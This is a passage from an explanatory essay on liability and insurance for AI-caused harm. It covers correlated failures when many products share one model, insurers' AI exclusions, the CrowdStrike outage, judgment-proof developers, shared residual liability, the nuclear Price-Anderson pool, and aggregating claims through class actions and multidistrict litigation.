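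Negligence suits can deter developers through bad publicity as well as damages. To prove carelessness, lawyers look for evidence of how the company made its decisions. The Raine family's complaint, for example, alleged that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o to market over the objections of some safety staff. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that damage to a company's reputation can deter it more than the damages it pays. Even if a court divides $40 million in damages among four developers, bad publicity about B's testing mostly hurts B.

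Ramakrishnan concedes that strict liability may give developers stronger reasons to take precautions when they can pay the damages, and is open to it for the most blatant malfunctions, but concludes that lawsuits cannot replace rules requiring developers to investigate dangers before release. A model by Chen et al. supports part of that conclusion, since regulation can work better for extreme risks, where full liability is impractical. For ordinary losses in the model, making AI companies pay more than the actual harm can discourage them from giving their products too much autonomy, even if it also reduces research.

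## Paying when many products fail at once

Patients cannot be compensated if the developers and their insurers run out of money, even if a court divides the loss correctly. This shortfall is more likely when many products share a model, because the claims tend to arrive together.

### What shared models do to an insurer's reserves

Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 clinics, and each has a 1 percent chance every year of owing one patient $100,000 for an AI dosing error. The insurer expects about 1,000 claims a year, costing $100 million, so it must charge each clinic at least $1,000.

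If the errors are independent, the total hardly changes from year to year. The standard deviation is √(100,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 31 claims, and $110 million would cover the claims in 999 years out of 1,000.

Now suppose the clinics are spread evenly over 100 models. Each model has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, and a failure injures one patient at each of the 1,000 clinics that use it. The average is still 1,000 claims a year, but they come in batches of 1,000. More than a third of years have no claims. To be as safe as before, though, the insurer needs enough money to cover five failures in one year. If the clinics shared fewer models, the batches would be larger.

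| Source of the errors | Average yearly claims | Money needed to pay in 999 years out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors at each clinic | $100 million | $110 million |
| 100 models, each used by 1,000 clinics | $100 million | $500 million |
| 4 models, each used by 25,000 clinics | $100 million | $2.5 billion |
| 1 model used by every clinic | $100 million | $10 billion |

Investors have to supply that money and leave it at risk. If they want 8 percent a year for doing so, the reserves needed when clinics share four models add $1,920 to each clinic's $1,000 premium, compared with $8 when the errors are independent. Signing up more clinics that use the same four models does not solve the problem, because each failure then costs more.

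A real flaw would rarely injure someone at every clinic, so these figures are exaggerated. But insurers do worry about one flaw causing many claims. The Decoder reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb one $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims.

### AI exclusions and new policies

Some insurers have responded by trying to exclude AI claims from their policies. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American had asked regulators to approve exclusions for AI claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*. WR Berkley's proposed wording would exclude any claim resulting from any use of AI. AIG told Illinois regulators that generative AI was a far-reaching technology and that claims were likely to increase, but said it had no immediate plans to use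 its exclusion.

Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, made optional exclusions for generative AI available from January 2026. The broadest applies to bodily injury, so a software firm whose general liability policy included it might have no cover for an overdose.

Other insurers have started to sell AI cover. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays when an AI tool performs worse than in an initial assessment. If a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95 percent to 85 percent, for example, the policy might cover the resulting claims. That would help a clinic whose assistant got worse after an update, but perhaps not one whose assistant had the dosing flaw from the start.

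Henson, in *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance*, expects growing liability to create demand for specialised policies, as it has for other unusual risks. Standard business policies usually exclude emotional harm without physical injury, a serious gap for chatbot makers. But insurers change slowly because a badly priced product can threaten their solvency, and the reinsurers that share their risks are cautious for the same reason. Henson warns that small firms unable to insure themselves may go bankrupt.

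### The CrowdStrike outage

The July 2024 CrowdStrike outage shows who pays when one faulty update disrupts many businesses. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft. Claims Journal's *Fortune 500’s Insured Losses for CrowdStrike Could Reach $1 Billion* (2024) reported an average loss of $44 million per company, but $143 million per airline.

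Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20 percent of the $5.4 billion. Two other firms estimated similar insured losses, from $300 million to $1.5 billion (Fortune, 2024). The rating agency Fitch's early estimate was much higher, at $5 billion to $9 billion worldwide.

Many large companies had agreed to bear the first part of any loss, and their policies had low limits. *CrowdStrike Disruption* (Cappelletti, 2024) adds that some cyber policies cover only malicious acts, while ordinary business interruption policies usually require physical damage. Policies that covered system failures often excluded the first four to twelve hours of an outage, and CrowdStrike published a fix within twelve hours. Insurers found the event manageable largely because their customers bore most of the cost.

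The customers could not easily pass that cost to CrowdStrike. Software contracts often limit the supplier's liability to the price of the software. Delta put its losses at $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyer said CrowdStrike's liability should be under $10 million (Associated Press, *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame*, 2024). The contract also excluded consequential damages, which usually means knock-on losses such as lost business (ASIS). CrowdStrike offered its customers about $60 million in credits, roughly 1 percent of Parametrix's loss estimate.

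Georgia courts generally do not let a contract excuse gross negligence, so the May 2025 ruling that let Delta try to prove it against CrowdStrike may matter a great deal (Reuters). A year later, the two companies were still gathering evidence. In its filing for the quarter to April 30, 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) said it could not estimate what the remaining claims might cost. It had offered some customers small settlements, which its insurance would cover in full.

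Airline passengers also brought a class action against CrowdStrike, but a federal judge dismissed it in June 2025 because the law that deregulated American airlines overrode their claims. The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal without giving reasons in *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (May 2026). Insurance disputes continue. A cyber insurer told a federal court in Illinois that it owed United Airlines nothing because others had already compensated the airline, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

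An AI developer whose model injured patients would have less protection than CrowdStrike, because neither a contract nor the economic loss rule would limit the patients' claims. The patients would recover more if the developer could pay, but the developer would also be more likely to go bankrupt.

### When the damage exceeds what a developer owns

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages it owes. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other carries a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion but earns more profit if nothing goes wrong. Under strict liability, the developer has no financial reason to choose the safer release, because either disaster would cost it everything it owns.

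Under a negligence rule, choosing the safer release might help the developer persuade a jury that it took reasonable care. Suppose the developer has $900 billion in assets and the safer release raises its chance of winning such a case by 20 percentage points. Its expected liability then falls by 1 percent × 20 percent × $900 billion, or $1.8 billion. It would give up to that much profit for the safer release, which reduces expected harm by $40 billion.

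In a more detailed example, Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets, a possible disaster costing $200 billion, and three safety programmes. The table's last column adds each programme's cost to the developer's expected payment under strict liability.

| Programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm | Developer's total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
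| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but under strict liability the developer chooses the basic one. A negligence rule works better if courts treat the advanced programme as reasonable care, because the developer can then spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is less than the basic programme's expected cost of $60 million.

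If courts required the comprehensive programme under a negligence rule, the developer would have to spend another $190 million to avoid an expected liability of only $50 million. It would do better to choose the basic programme and risk bankruptcy. These figures do not support Ramakrishnan's claim that negligence, too, gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme. Managers who feared for their jobs or reputations might still choose more safety. But for the largest risks, neither rule is enough unless someone else's money is also at stake.

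### Making the other developers pay the shortfall

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if one leading developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay in full, the others should have to cover the rest. Friedman bases this on the state guaranty associations that pay policyholders when an insurance company fails.

Friedman has far larger disasters in mind, but the dosing example shows the steps. With risk-weighted shares for the untraced injuries, D owes $25 million in total. Suppose it has only $5 million.

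1. A court first finds D liable under the ordinary law, or whatever rule has replaced it.
2. D pays until it has nothing left, so the patients receive $5 million.
3. A, B and C pay the remaining $20 million in proportion to the risk each creates. Their risk-weighted shares are 25, 37.5 and 12.5 percent, so A pays $6.67 million, B $10 million and C $3.33 million.

At present, D's patients bear that $20 million, and D's competitors have little reason to care whether D's model is safe. Under Friedman's plan, the competitors would lose money if the model failed, so they might share safety tools with D, insist on outside audits, or set up a mutual insurer that charged safer members less, as many large American law firms have done. Friedman argues that developers understand the technology better than regulators and can act faster.

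The plan gives D no more incentive to take risks at its competitors' expense than it has now, because D still loses everything before they pay. Friedman acknowledges that it may sometimes be better to keep a failing developer in business, for example if it is close to a safety breakthrough. D's competitors could then start paying earlier, perhaps through loans that D must repay, but D would have less incentive to take care because it would no longer lose everything first.

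Collusion is a greater danger, because companies that meet to discuss one another's safety can also discuss prices. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would be legal under antitrust law but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. A regulator should have to approve each agreement under such an exemption, because otherwise developers would decide for themselves which restrictions were about safety.

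The plan could also keep new companies out of the market. If a large developer left $100 billion unpaid, a start-up with a 1 percent share would owe $1 billion and probably fail. Investors might refuse to fund a start-up facing that risk. State guaranty associations limit this problem by capping what they collect from each insurer in a year. Legislators could do the same for AI, though victims would then wait longer for their money.

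Careful developers would object that they were paying for someone else's carelessness. Friedman answers that safer companies would pay less. But the proposed formula would estimate risk from figures such as computing power, model parameters and AI revenue, which mostly measure size. With the revenue shares from the earlier table, A would pay $10.4 million of D's shortfall and B $7.8 million, although A's model is safer and causes less harm in total. Actual failure rates would be fairer where they exist, but there are none for catastrophes that have never happened.

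Correlated failure is the biggest problem for this plan. A guaranty association works because most insurers are still solvent when one fails. If all four developers' models learned the same dosing error from the same data, A, B and C would already be paying their own patients when they were asked to cover what D owed. Shared liability therefore works better when one developer is reckless than when the whole industry has the same flaw.

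### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear pool

A legislature could instead require each developer to carry insurance, as drivers must. The insurer would have a reason to inspect the model before setting a price. But if insurers refuse to cover AI, the requirement would amount to a ban on releasing models unless the government provided the insurance.

For nuclear accidents, the United States combines compulsory insurance with an industry fund. Under the Price-Anderson Act, passed in 1957 and amended several times since, each large reactor must carry $500 million of liability insurance from a pool of private insurers. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a small surcharge. They pay only after an accident, in yearly instalments, so the money does not sit idle beforehand. With about 95 reactors,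 the insurance and contributions total roughly $16 billion.

The insurance covers suppliers and contractors as well as the operator, so victims do not have to work out which company made the faulty part. In the most serious accidents, operators must give up several defences, including the argument that they were careful. In return, the Act limits total liability to the money in the two layers. If that is not enough, Congress has promised to consider further help but has not guaranteed any.

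The private insurers paid about $71 million over the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and the operators have never had to use the second layer. The system has therefore never faced a disaster large enough to test it.

The next table applies these ideas to D, again with $5 million in assets and $25 million in damages. It assumes compulsory insurance of $15 million and a nuclear-style pool in which each developer, including D, contributes up to $2 million.

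| Arrangement | D pays | D's insurer pays | A, B and C pay | Patients receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5 million | $0 | $0 | $5 million |
| Compulsory insurance | $5 million | $15 million | $0 | $20 million |
| Shared residual liability | $5 million | $0 | $20 million | $25 million |
| Nuclear-style pool | $2 million | $15 million | $6 million | $23 million |

Under the nuclear-style pool, D keeps $3 million while its patients are $2 million short, because the law caps D's liability along with everyone else's. An AI version should make the responsible developer use up its own assets before the cap protects it. The cap is still useful to the other developers and their insurers because it lets them calculate the most they might lose.

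Nuclear power is also easier to insure this way, because an accident at one reactor rarely means that others will fail the same week, and the Act spreads the cost over about 95 reactors. Four developers whose models may share a flaw offer one another much less protection.

### Bringing the claims together

A thousand separate trials would use up money that could go to patients. Suppose it costs $300,000 to hire the experts needed to prove that B's model was defective. One patient with a $100,000 loss could not afford them, but the 225 patients whose harm was traced to B could share the cost for about $1,333 each.

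A class action lets a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone with a similar claim. Before allowing a class action for damages, a federal judge must usually find that the questions the members share outweigh those that differ from member to member. The result binds every member who has not opted out.

Shared models can make it easier for people to sue as a class. In 2011 the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Walmart as a class for discrimination, largely because thousands of local managers had decided pay and promotions. If one model had made those decisions, the women could have tested it for bias and relied on the same evidence.

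Patients traced to B could share evidence too, but their cases might still differ in several ways:

- the version of the model that each clinic used
- the instructions and safety checks that each software firm added
- whether the nurse should have noticed the mistake
- whether the overdose or an earlier illness caused the injury
- how much each patient lost

Chatbots create a further difficulty, because each user has a different conversation and the same question can produce different answers. A class of people whom chatbots misled about their medicines might need thousands of transcripts to prove what each person was told.

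Good records could remove some of these differences. An expert could put the question from each clinic's log to a corrected version of the model several times and count how often it gave the right dose. The whole group could then use one method to prove causation, though the judge would have to accept statistical evidence. The 400 untraced patients would find it harder to form a class under the ordinary rules, because each would need separate evidence of which model the clinic had used. Market-share liability would remove the need for that evidence, and the market shares would be an issue common to the whole class.

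American judges seldom allow class actions for physical injuries, because the victims' medical histories and losses vary so much. In 1997 the Supreme Court rejected a proposed settlement for a huge class of people exposed to asbestos, partly because members who were already ill wanted money immediately, while healthy members needed a fund that would last. A judge can sometimes certify a class on a single issue, such as whether B's model was defective, and leave causation and damages to separate trials.

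Multidistrict litigation is the more likely route. A panel of federal judges can send cases with common factual questions to one judge, who oversees evidence gathering and makes preliminary rulings for all of them. Each patient keeps a separate claim, so the cases need not be as similar as in a class action. The judge often holds a few test trials to help the parties agree on a settlement. Cases that do not settle go back to their original courts for trial.

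This procedure can gather claims against several companies with different products. Henson discusses federal litigation in California in which the plaintiffs accuse Meta, Snap, ByteDance and Google of designing their social media platforms to be addictive. Patients could likewise bring A, B, C and D before one judge, who could order all four to produce their logs. But the panel can transfer only federal cases, so claims in state courts would continue separately unless the judges chose to coordinate.

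Gathering the claims also affects who gets paid when a developer cannot pay everyone. Suppose developer D's model injured 250 patients and D has $5 million. If the patients sue one at a time, the first 50 to win could collect $100,000 each and leave nothing for the other 200. Dividing the money equally would give each patient $20,000. Neither a class action nor a multidistrict case guarantees equal division, since patients may be free to leave the class or refuse a settlement. A bankruptcy court can impose it by stopping the separate lawsuits. It can also set money aside for people whose injuries have not yet appeared, as with the asbestos trusts.
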